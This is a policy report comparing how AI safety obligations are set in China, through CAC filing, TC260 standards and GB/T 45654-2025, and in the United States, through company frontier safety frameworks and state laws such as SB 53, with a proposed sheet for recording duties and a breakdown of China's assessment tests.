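# Locating AI Safety Obligations in State Rules and Company Policies in China and the United States

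## Why safety duties are written in different places in China and the United States

Most developers of the world's most capable AI models are American or Chinese, and they have safety duties in both countries. A duty, or obligation, is a stated requirement or promise that a named developer do a specific thing under specific conditions, such as testing a model before release or reporting an accident to the government. Legislatures and regulators write some duties, industry bodies write others as pledges for companies to sign, and companies put others in their own policies. American developers set out many of their duties in published company documents, while Chinese developers meet many of theirs by complying with national rules, technical standards and regulators' procedures. Someone who searches only company documents or only state rules will therefore find more duties in one country than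 in the other, partly because of where they searched.

In July the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI developers, reported whether each of nine companies had a frontier safety framework. This is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what safeguards follow. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had one. The three Chinese companies in the sample, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, did not.

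China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures) set requirements for launching any service offered to the Chinese public that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the provider must first register its model with the regulator, a procedure called filing (*bei'an* in Chinese), and pass a security assessment consisting of testing and documentation. No US federal statute requires OpenAI or Anthropic to do the equivalent.

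The three Chinese companies have duties but no published framework, and the duties do not necessarily make up for its absence. Chinese filing mainly concerns the content a service shows its users, whereas frontier safety frameworks address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from causes such as AI-assisted weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by the norms of places where companies govern themselves and publish documents about it. It still advised all three to publish a framework, and it reported the view that leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

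### The levels and the institutions

The level of an obligation refers to whether a company, an industry body or the state wrote it. "State" here means government at any tier, including national and provincial rules in China and federal and state law in the United States. Level is separate from legal force, which is what happens to a developer that breaks the obligation. For example, a government committee can issue a voluntary standard, and a legislature can require a company to keep its own promises.

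The central institution in China is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that runs the filing system. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called it the clear bureaucratic leader in AI governance, though he thought its position might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, the CAC's main expertise. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signed the CAC's earlier rules on algorithms and also leads its own rulemaking. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued measures on the ethics review of AI research, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An MIIT research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and has published safety commitments for companies to sign.

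The detailed requirements come from TC260, the national technical committee that drafts cybersecurity and AI security standards. Chinese national standards carry the prefix GB if they are mandatory and GB/T if they are formally voluntary, or "recommended". The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), a state-backed body whose members come from industry, organised the safety commitments that seventeen companies signed in December 2024.

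In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments, and the response shows how these bodies divide the work. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. TC260 drafted a practice guide covering installation through removal, and the AIIA collected good practice from cloud providers and ran security tests, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Almost none of China's response appeared in the published policies of individual developers.

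The United States has no counterpart to the CAC. Congress could bind every developer in the country with one statute, but it has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models, and the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA have relevant expertise. But no single agency is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026). A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating cyber capabilities, in which companies take part voluntarily.

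State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. A state's attorney general, its chief law officer, can sue developers that break such laws.

### Two beginnings, a few weeks apart

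The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It had worked on the policy with METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. METR published a general proposal for such policies later that month.

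Although the dates nearly coincide, the histories behind them are quite different. Sheehan traces China's rules back to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms, rather than editors under party guidance, decided what each user read. That concern led to a regulation on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021. The regulation created an algorithm registry, to which developers had to submit information about their training data and a security self-assessment. The CAC and its partner ministries used the registry again in their November 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", a term covering synthetic text, images, audio and video. They finished those rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

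Draft rules on generative AI followed in April 2023. The draft would have required training data and model outputs to be "true and accurate", a standard that Sheehan suspected no chatbot could meet. The final Interim Measures were much less restrictive. By then the registry, the self-assessment and the lead regulator were in place, so in August 2023 China was extending a system for governing online content to a new kind of product.

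Anthropic had no such system to extend, and it started from a different concern. The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky later described this kind of policy as an "if-then commitment", in which the developer must have safeguard Y in place if a model has capability X. He argued that companies could make these commitments without first agreeing on whether catastrophe was near, and that voluntary versions could serve as prototypes for later regulation. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to a METR count reported by Zhang and colleagues.

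### Why the two traditions grew apart

The most direct explanation is that the two countries control market access differently. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reviews comparative work that contrasts a market-driven American approach with a centralised Chinese one. In one of the studies reviewed, Giardini and Fritz write that American rules tend to prohibit certain conduct, while China licenses certain AI systems. A provider that needs clearance before launch therefore writes its safety documents for the regulator and gains little from an extra public one. A provider that can launch without clearance has to publish something if it wants customers, legislators or its own staff to believe it is cautious.

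The legal scholar Angela Zhang writes that the Chinese government is simultaneously policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator. She is discussing the tensions this creates inside the state, but it presumably also makes companies reluctant to announce safety thresholds that no official has asked for. Consistent with this, Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety more as a matter of compliance than as a research priority of their own, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

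Another explanation concerns how Chinese rules develop over time. Zhang and colleagues summarise work by Zeng, Liang and Zhang that describes a shift from "soft law first" towards a combination of soft and binding law. FIIA's *China’s approach to AI standardisation* (2024) points out that a standard is not binding when a committee issues it, but a government can later write it into a regulation. Local pilots can also become national standards, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe for autonomous driving and financial AI in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*.

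China's choice of where to write safety duties is partly deliberate. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and two co-authors argue that bureaucratic regulators cannot keep pace with rapid technical change and should match their tools to the type of risk, an approach they call "agile governance". China has since taken a comprehensive AI law off its 2025 legislative agenda, and China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* argues that standards now serve many of the purposes such a law would have served. A developer that expects a recommended standard to become a filing requirement has good reason to follow it closely, and less reason to publish its own thresholds, which the next version of the standard might contradict.

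Chinese companies also help write the standards. Siddiqui and colleagues observe from the author lists that the drafters come from universities, industry and government, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that TC260 gathered views from across the AI community for its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework. Companies can even influence the choice of words. Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a replacement for the politically toxic "deepfakes", and Sheehan found the company's term in the title of the final regulation. A Chinese developer's ideas about safety may therefore appear unattributed in a collective text, where an American developer would have put them in a signed policy. This is at most a difference of degree, since Siddiqui and colleagues list standards bodies, testimony at hearings and the movement of staff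 between companies and government as routes of corporate influence on AI policy generally.

American companies regulated themselves through public frameworks partly because they had no federal statute to comply with, which is the usual explanation. China has no comprehensive AI statute either, though, and the more important difference seems to be administrative. The CAC already had authority over online services and a registry to put them in, so it could write binding measures within months of ChatGPT's release. No American agency was in that position in 2023.

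Voluntary texts have turned into law in both China and the United States. In the United States, SB 53 made a practice that companies had invented compulsory for the largest of them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes governments and companies as coevolving. The Chinese texts mostly began in committees attached to the state, while the American ones began inside companies.

### Where the explanations are contested

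China's regulations cannot be the whole reason that its developers lack safety frameworks, because Mistral, the French company in the Future of Life Institute's sample, has not published one either. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) joined seventeen other companies in promising to publish frameworks. None of the three has done so. Zhang and colleagues count eight of the twenty signatories that have not kept the promise, including five from outside China. The simplest reading of Z.ai's case is that it is one of those eight, and China's filing system does not explain away that failure.

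Some people who spoke to the Asia Society offered the rival explanation that American restrictions on chip exports leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power to spare for testing. Chinese companies have an obvious interest in saying this, though it may well be partly true. It would explain limited test results better than missing documents, since writing down thresholds and planned responses takes very little computing power.

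The more serious dispute is over whether the Chinese state has taken on the duties that American companies write for themselves. It plainly has for content, but the evidence suggests that it has not for catastrophic risk. China Daily, a state newspaper, describes the Interim Measures as mainly regulating services while leaving room for model development, and dangerous capabilities are properties of the model. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association representing China among the world's AI safety institutes gave the country a voice abroad without imposing binding frontier safety requirements that might hold back Chinese developers. They also judged that the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes China as trying to advance frontier safety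 without heavy-handed regulation. If these accounts are right, a good part of what American frameworks cover has no binding counterpart at any level in China, and attributing the difference to "the regulatory environment" would hide that gap.

That gap is probably not due to a lack of regulatory power. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Chinese regulators could enforce frontier frameworks because they already enforce content rules far more onerous than anything American companies face. China Media Project is more critical, asking why a country so keen to regulate AI still trails the United States on basic safeguards against misuse.

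AI companies in the United States are subject to government intervention as well as their own voluntary promises. In June 2026, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute. The government can evidently take a model off the market, even though it has no standing procedure for approving one before release. Company promises have also proved easy to revise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

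Several of these scholars think the two traditions could be combined. Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators allow registration only if a developer maintains a frontier safety framework and passes tests for dangerous capabilities. This would add an American company practice to a Chinese filing procedure that the CAC already runs.

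## Deciding what counts as an obligation and how to record it

A safety framework can be a company's own promise or a requirement of California law. It could also become a condition of registering a model in China, if regulators adopted the proposal by Zhang and colleagues. To compare these cases, an analyst has to break each document into separate duties and describe every duty in the same terms.

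A duty needs a developer, an act, and the conditions under which the developer must perform it, and many sentences in safety documents lack at least one of these. The companies that signed the AIIA commitments promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public", which includes all three. The principle "prevent loss of control", which TC260 added to its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025, specifies neither a developer nor a particular act.

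References to standards in Chinese laws need the same care. In *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations*, Li and Cui (2026) distinguish provisions that make compliance with a standard part of a legal duty, provisions that offer a standard as one acceptable way to comply, and provisions that only deal with developing standards. Article 17 of the Data Security Law, under which the state promotes a system of data security standards, is of the last kind, so a developer cannot breach it. The verbs are a useful clue, since *yingdang* ("shall") and *bixu* ("must") normally introduce a requirement, while *guli* ("encourage"), *keyi* ("may") and *cankao* ("refer to") do not.

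### A recording sheet

The recording sheet below is this report's own proposal, not an established form. The right-hand column gives an example entry for one duty, the security assessment in China's Interim Measures, based mostly on Zhang and colleagues' account.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The developer, or the class of developers | Providers of public generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
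| Trigger | The event or threshold that activates the duty | Launching such a service in China |
| Required act | One act, with any exceptions | Pass a security assessment |
| Risk addressed | The harm that the act should reduce | Mainly harmful content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct and violations of individual rights |
| Level | Company, industry body or state, with the tier of government | State (national) |
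| Legal force | Binding, binding through another rule, or voluntary | Binding (departmental rule) |
| Enforcer | Whoever can act on a breach | CAC |
| Sanction | The penalty and the clause that imposes it | Not yet traced |
| Public evidence | Whether outsiders can read the duty and check compliance | The rule is public; the assessment goes to the regulator |
| Date in force | The day the duty starts to apply | 15 August 2023 |

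Each row of the sheet should hold one duty. The filing required by the Interim Measures belongs in its own row because it is a different act from the Measures' other requirements. A company's promise to test a model and publish the results needs two rows, since the company might test the model without publishing the results.

An entry of "none" means that an offender faces no penalty, so the analyst can use it only after looking for a penalty in the document and in the laws behind it. Until then, the entry is "not yet traced".

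The analyst should fill in the risk field from the harms that the provider must test for or prevent, because titles are a poor guide to the risk. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so English versions of a title can differ. For example, in March 2024 TC260 issued TC260-003, a technical document on generative AI services. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, while SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, calls it "Basic Security Requirements".

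The date a document is issued or enacted can also mislead, because its provisions may take effect later. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as GB/T 45654-2025, is the recommended standard for generative AI services. The authorities issued it on 25 April 2025 and TC260 posted it on 30 June, but the sheet should list only 1 November, the date it took effect. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, but its framework requirement remains a future duty until January 2027.

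### Ranking Chinese instruments by legal force

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, ranks binding instruments, placing statutes above the State Council's administrative regulations and both above departmental rules and local legislation. That hierarchy does not include standards or guidance, so the lower half of the ranking used here is based on how much force each kind of document has on its own.

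| Rank | Instrument | Legal force on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statute, such as the Cybersecurity Law | Binding nationwide |
| 2 | Administrative regulation of the State Council | Binding nationwide |
| 3 | Departmental rule, such as the Interim Measures | Binding nationwide within the department's authority |
| 3 | Local regulation of a provincial or city people's congress | Binding within its territory |
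| 4 | Mandatory standard (GB) | Binding through the Standardization Law |
| 5 | Recommended standard (GB/T), such as GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary unless a binding rule relies on it |
| 6 | TC260 technical document or practice guide | Voluntary unless a binding rule relies on it |
| 7 | Policy guidance, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework | None |
| 8 | Draft of any of these | None |

Local regulations share third place with departmental rules because the Legislation Law does not fix which ranks higher. If the two conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council can decide in favor of the local regulation, but if it prefers the departmental rule, it must refer the question to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Ranking local regulations below standards because they are only local would treat binding law as weaker than voluntary text.

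A departmental rule may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. It is useful to record that basis next to a rule such as the Interim Measures, because it may also contain the sanction.

Agencies also issue notices and opinions, which fall outside the Legislation Law's list. *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* (Chen and Liu, 2024) describes these "administrative normative documents" as generally binding and, in the view of some scholars, a source of law in practice. A notice from the CAC could therefore matter more to a developer than a recommended standard. The title usually shows which kind a document is, because agencies call these documents "notices", "opinions" or "provisions", and committees call theirs "standards", "specifications" or "guides".

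Scholars disagree about whether mandatory standards are themselves law. In a 2020 case about plant varieties, the Supreme People's Court treated a mandatory standard for soybeans as having the force of an administrative regulation. Chen and Liu consider this a mistake because a standard contains technical requirements and China's drafting rules keep penalties out of standards, so the compulsion has to come from a law. Sun (2024), in *The Legal Logic and Realization of Technical Standards*, instead classifies technical standards as a kind of legal norm, partly because laws refer to them and officials rely on them heavily in enforcement.

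Chen and Liu's account is more useful for filling in the sheet because it shows where to look for the sanction. The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) bans the sale or provision of products and services that fail a mandatory standard. Offenders face civil claims, entries in their credit records and, in serious cases, prosecution. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), which governs mandatory standards, also requires each one to have a supervising department and a legal basis for dealing with breaches, neither of which a recommended standard needs.

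Drafts come last because they can still change, as the draft Interim Measures did. But a developer may learn more about its future duties from a draft of a binding rule than from finished guidance.

### Ranking American instruments

The American ranking runs from federal statute to company promise.

| Rank | Instrument | Legal force on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal statute | Binding nationwide, and overrides conflicting state law |
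| 2 | Federal regulation or agency order under a statute, such as the order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 | Binding on those it covers |
| 3 | State statute, such as SB 53 | Binding on the developers it covers |
| 4 | Executive order without a statutory power over companies | Directs federal agencies, not developers |
| 5 | Joint pledge, such as the Seoul commitments | Voluntary |
| 6 | Company framework or other company promise | Voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding |

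A state AI law ranks above an executive order, even though the president signs the order, because generally only an act of Congress can override state AI laws, as Zhang and colleagues note. A December 2025 executive order did not change that. In the last two places, a joint pledge ranks slightly above a company's own framework because no company can rewrite the pledge alone, though any company can ignore it. SB 53 moves some company frameworks out of last place by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

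Company promises also differ in how firmly they bind the people who make them. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI's framework because the company's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. Such exceptions belong in the field for the required act, because "do not deploy above this threshold" is a different duty from "do not deploy above this threshold unless the leadership decides otherwise".

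### How a recommended standard gains force

A recommended standard is voluntary, but a company can still break the law by failing to meet it. For generative AI services, the process has four steps.

1. A binding rule imposes a general duty. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires certain providers to pass a security assessment.
2. A standards committee writes the technical criteria. SESEC described TC260-003 as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* had already matched an earlier draft to the provisions of the Interim Measures. GB/T 45654-2025 followed as a national standard.
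3. The regulator uses those criteria to decide whether a provider has met the general duty.
4. A provider that fails the criteria fails the assessment. If it launches anyway, it breaches the Interim Measures, and any penalty comes from them or from the laws behind them.

The third step, in which a voluntary text becomes a practical requirement, needs its own evidence. The introduction to GB/T 45654-2025 presents the standard as support for filing, testing and evaluation, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That shows what the drafters intended, but an analyst needs filing instructions, official guidance or decisions that apply the criteria to show what the regulator does. Li and Cui find that in China generally, when the authorities issue a regulation first and a supporting standard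 later, the standard becomes the basis for judging compliance in administrative practice, even though the regulation never cites it.

An explicit citation is easier to prove. A 2007 rule on information security, which Chen and Liu discuss, required operators to build their systems "in accordance with" two named standards and "with reference to" several others. One of the two and most of the others were recommended standards. Chen and Liu argue that citation made all of them compulsory, though "with reference to" seems to leave operators more room. If a citation includes the standard's year, only that version counts. Otherwise the latest version applies automatically, so a committee can change a company's duties by revising the standard, without anyone amending the rule.

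Li and Cui think a standard may fill in the technical detail of a legal duty but may not create a new one, and they worry that China has no proper procedure for checking that a cited standard stays within that limit. They advise legislators to cite a mandatory standard if they want it to be the only way to comply. European law often counts meeting a standard as compliance but leaves other methods open. Li and Cui found no Chinese example of this approach.

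The process breaks down if no binding rule relies on the standard. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) describes TC260's September 2025 emergency response guide as covering how to grade and respond to security incidents in generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide recommends automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. If no binding rule relies on the guide, a provider that does no such monitoring departs from recommended practice but breaks no rule, because there is no general duty for the regulator to judge it against.

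China does require providers to report incidents, so an analyst would have to check whether regulators use the guide to judge compliance with that requirement. The analyst would need evidence that they do, not just a reporting rule on a related subject, to change the entry from "voluntary" to "binding through another rule". The wording of a statute can also exclude recommended standards. For example, the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow the mandatory requirements of national standards, which does not make a GB/T standard binding.

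Even a standard that no rule relies on can have legal consequences if a company adopts it. Parties can write the standard into a contract. The Standardization Law also requires companies to announce which standards they apply, and a company whose services fall short of a standard it has announced can face civil claims. A Chinese company could therefore bind itself by declaring its own "enterprise standard" on dangerous capabilities. An ordinary policy document on its website would probably not count as an enterprise standard.

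### Five possible findings

Once the sheet is complete, the analyst can take a duty that exists in one country and identify its status in the other. There are five possible findings.

| Finding | When to use it | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Present in company policy | The developer has published or signed a promise to do the act | Anthropic's framework commits it to testing for dangerous capabilities |
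| Present in state rules with the same content | A state document requires the same act, under similar conditions, for the same risk | China requires testing for discriminatory output before a public launch |
| Present but about a different risk | The act matches but the harm does not | China requires testing before launch, but mainly for content rather than help with weapons |
| Not found at any level | A search of company, industry and state documents has turned up nothing | No company policy, pledge or state rule mentions the act |
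| Unknown because the documents are unpublished | There is reason to believe that a relevant document exists, but outsiders cannot read it | DeepSeek has reportedly tested for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities without publishing the results |

A signed industry pledge counts as company policy here, with "industry body" entered as its level. More than one finding can apply to the same duty. For example, a large American developer may promise in its own policy to assess catastrophic risk while SB 53 also requires it to do so, and the analyst should record both. A duty can be "present in state rules" without being binding, so if the only match is a recommended standard, the legal force field has to show that.

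The hardest distinction is between "not found" and "unknown", because any company might have a secret policy on anything. The analyst therefore records "unknown" only when there is some positive sign that a document exists, such as a press report, a survey answer or a filing procedure that would have produced one. Otherwise, the analyst records "not found" and lists what was searched and when. Unpublished documents can also establish little about obligations. DeepSeek's reported tests, for example, suggest that the company ran tests, but not that it has a duty to run them again.

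### Two opposite errors

A company can have a duty that appears in none of its own documents, and readers who rely on those documents can easily miss it. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, but the Interim Measures oblige providers of public services to pass an assessment whether or not they publish a policy. Similarly, an American developer's duties under SB 53 do not depend on its having written them down. DeepSeek has also publicly promised to assess its models before release, by signing the AIIA commitments. The missing framework shows only that DeepSeek has published no policy of its own on dangerous capabilities, thresholds and safeguards.

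The sheet has a separate field for public evidence because a duty can exist even when outsiders cannot check it. Counting such a duty as absent is a reasonable way to grade transparency but a poor way to establish what the law requires, because an analyst could not tell a company that withholds evidence from one that has no duty.

Readers of regulations are prone to the reverse mistake of inferring that a risk is covered because regulation exists. China regulates generative AI, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that its current measures mainly address content and security problems. A reader who infers from these measures that Chinese developers have duties concerning catastrophic risk is again relying on a faulty premise, in this case that regulating a technology covers its serious risks.

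A document that names the right risk creates an obligation for a developer only if it also applies to that developer, its trigger covers the activity, and it has legal force. The AI Safety Governance Framework names weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is non-binding. An assessment triggered by public launch does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. In the United States, SB 53's framework requirement applies only to large developers, so a small developer may have no such duty even in a state with a frontier AI law.

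The best defence of this inference is that a powerful regulator can step in whenever it sees a danger, whether or not the rules cover it. But until officials use that power, it puts no duty on the developer to run any particular test or stop at any particular threshold. Chinese regulators may well have such a power, and the American government showed that it had something similar when it suspended Fable 5.

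### Whether companies keep promises better than they follow voluntary standards

The ranking tables do not show how a company's own promise compares in practice with a draft or recommended state standard. Both are formally voluntary. A company may take its own promise more seriously because it chose the wording and customers and staff can hold it to that, or it may take the standard more seriously because the next version could be binding.

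The record of company promises is mixed at best. The Future of Life Institute reported in its July 2026 index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Revising a promise is different from breaking it, and a company that revises openly may comply with every version. But a promise gives little protection if the company drops it when it nears the threshold, however good its compliance record.

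Evidence on recommended standards is harder to find because providers send their assessments to the regulator rather than publishing them. Even with that evidence, comparing compliance with GB/T 45654-2025 to compliance with a company promise would be unfair, because a provider that needs to pass an assessment has a strong reason to meet the standard's criteria. A fair comparison would use a standard that no binding rule relies on. The emergency response guide may be one.

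Even then, high compliance could be misleading. Companies tend to promise what they already intend to do, and Chinese companies help draft the standards they later follow. A convincing study would compare companies that had promised a specific expensive measure, such as continuous monitoring for misuse, with companies that only had a voluntary standard recommending it. It would also need data on what each company did beforehand. Until such evidence exists, there is no good reason to treat either kind of document as more reliable, and the analyst should record both as voluntary.

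## Reading China's filing and security assessment rules

The security assessment used as the example on the recording sheet is one step in launching a chatbot in China. No single document describes all the steps, so a provider has to read the Interim Measures alongside an older rule on algorithms, its local government's filing instructions and a recommended standard.

### Which services have to file

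Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to "the public within the territory" of China. All such services must follow the content rules in Article 4, which include a ban on inciting separatism. Article 17 also requires filing and a security assessment, but only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The archive AGORA carries an unofficial English version of the Measures by China Law Translate.

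The Interim Measures do not define that phrase. A 2018 rule on security assessments for internet services gives examples, including forums, chat rooms, public accounts, short video and live streaming. It also covers any other service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilise people to act. The rule probably covers a general-purpose chatbot open to anyone, but it might not cover a public tool that only removes the background from photographs.

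A company can be a provider under the Interim Measures without running its own app, because the definition includes organisations that offer generative AI through an API, as the law firm Han Kun Law Offices (2023) points out. Han Kun also reads the deep synthesis rules as requiring filings from both the companies that run the final service and their "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying model or algorithm.

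### From assessment to launch

Guangzhou's municipal filing guide describes algorithm filing and large-model filing as separate procedures. Together with the security assessment, they form the following route.

1. The provider assesses its training data, model and service, and documents the results.
2. For large-model filing, the provincial CAC office submits the application upwards to the national CAC, which publishes the filing numbers of successful applicants.
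3. For algorithm filing, the provider uses the CAC's online system. It submits a letter of commitment, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the information to be made public.
4. After launch, the provider keeps its filings up to date and meets continuing duties on content, users and security.

A company that builds a public service by calling a model someone else has already filed goes through registration (*dengji*) instead of filing. Whether a Chinese product runs on its company's own model therefore matters, because an analyst may learn little from a registered service about how anyone tested the underlying model. That evidence is in another company's filing.

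Article 24 of the algorithm rule, quoted in the Guangzhou guide, gives a provider ten working days to file its algorithm, counted from the day it starts providing the service. Its wording therefore allows algorithm filing after launch. Large-model filing, which the guide calls filing for "going online", must come before launch. According to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, the regulator has 30 working days to complete an algorithm filing or reject it with reasons. The provider must report changes within ten working days and deregister within 20 working days of ending the service.

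Article 17 is also less explicit than most summaries of it. It requires the provider to "carry out" a security assessment under the relevant state rules and to complete algorithm filing. It does not mention passing an assessment or name large-model filing as a separate procedure. The requirement to pass comes from the filing process, in which the regulator can decline to issue a number. The recording sheet should therefore list the required act as "carry out" instead of "pass", and it should have a separate row for obtaining a large-model filing, with the official filing instructions as evidence.

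### The 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025

The assessment criteria are in the recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025, which sets requirements for training data, the model and the safety measures around the service. Appendix A lists the risks and Appendix B describes how to test for them. The drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI, but not Z.ai.

Appendix A divides 31 risks into five groups. The last column below is calculated from the minimum number of test questions Appendix B sets for each risk.

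| Group | Risks | What they include | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
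| Violating others' rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information | 140 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unreliable content in uses such as medicine, finance and automatic control | 40 |

The first four groups cover much of the content that Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits, in similar words. This part of the standard mostly adds technical detail to an existing legal duty.

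The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or a model escaping human control. The closest is the promotion of terrorism or extremism, which concerns what a text advocates, while American frameworks cover what a model enables someone to do. A catch-all for other content prohibited by law could cover some dangerous instructions, but a provider could still meet the minimum number of questions for every risk without measuring any dangerous capability.

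### Checking the training data

A provider must check each source of training data, such as a website domain, data supplier or open dataset, before and after collecting from it. Before collection, the provider takes a random sample and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal or unhealthy". After collection, it samples the data again and may not train on it if the share is above 5%. "Illegal or unhealthy" mainly means content showing any of the 29 risks in the first four groups.

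The provider must filter all its data before training, even data from acceptable sources, using methods such as keywords, classification models (software that sorts content into categories) and human spot checks. Appendix B sets two tests for the filtered data. People check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of each type, and at least 98% must be clean. A provider may collect data from a source with 4.5% bad content, but an unfiltered dataset with that proportion would fail the human check.

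The provider also needs proof that it was entitled to use the data:

- for open data, compliance with the licence or a separate authorisation;
- for data it collected itself, collection records, with nothing taken from sites whose crawler settings forbid it;
- for purchased data, a valid contract and evidence of the data's source, quality and safety;
- for users' inputs, a record of their authorisation.

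The standard requires consent or another legal basis for training on personal information. CSET's English translation has "and" instead of "or", which makes the requirement look stricter than the Chinese original. The standard also calls for several sources in each language and a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign data, but gives no ratio.

These checks have few counterparts in a typical frontier safety framework, so an analyst who starts from American documents could miss them. Another example is the requirement that providers train and test the people who label data. The person who labels an item also may not review it.

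### Question banks and pass rates

To test the model itself, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every type of content it produces. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130 questions, 850 of them on core values and discrimination. The provider decides how to distribute the remaining 870 or more.

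Two further banks, each with at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses the right ones. The first contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the same 17 risks. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups, heroic martyrs, gender and health. This stops a provider from passing simply by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject. Providers should update all three banks at least monthly. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they update weekly.

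The hypothetical example below concerns a text-only chatbot trained on two million items. The provider tests version A, retrains the model to refuse less often, and tests version B. The samples are the smallest that Appendix B allows.

| Test | Sample | Result needed | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 3,860 (96.5%) | Same data |
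| Training data checked by software | 200,000 items | At least 98% clean | 197,000 (98.5%) | Same data |
| Answers checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 938 (93.8%) | 919 (91.9%) |
| Answers checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 952 (95.2%) | 930 (93.0%) |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 291 (97.0%) | 286 (95.3%) |
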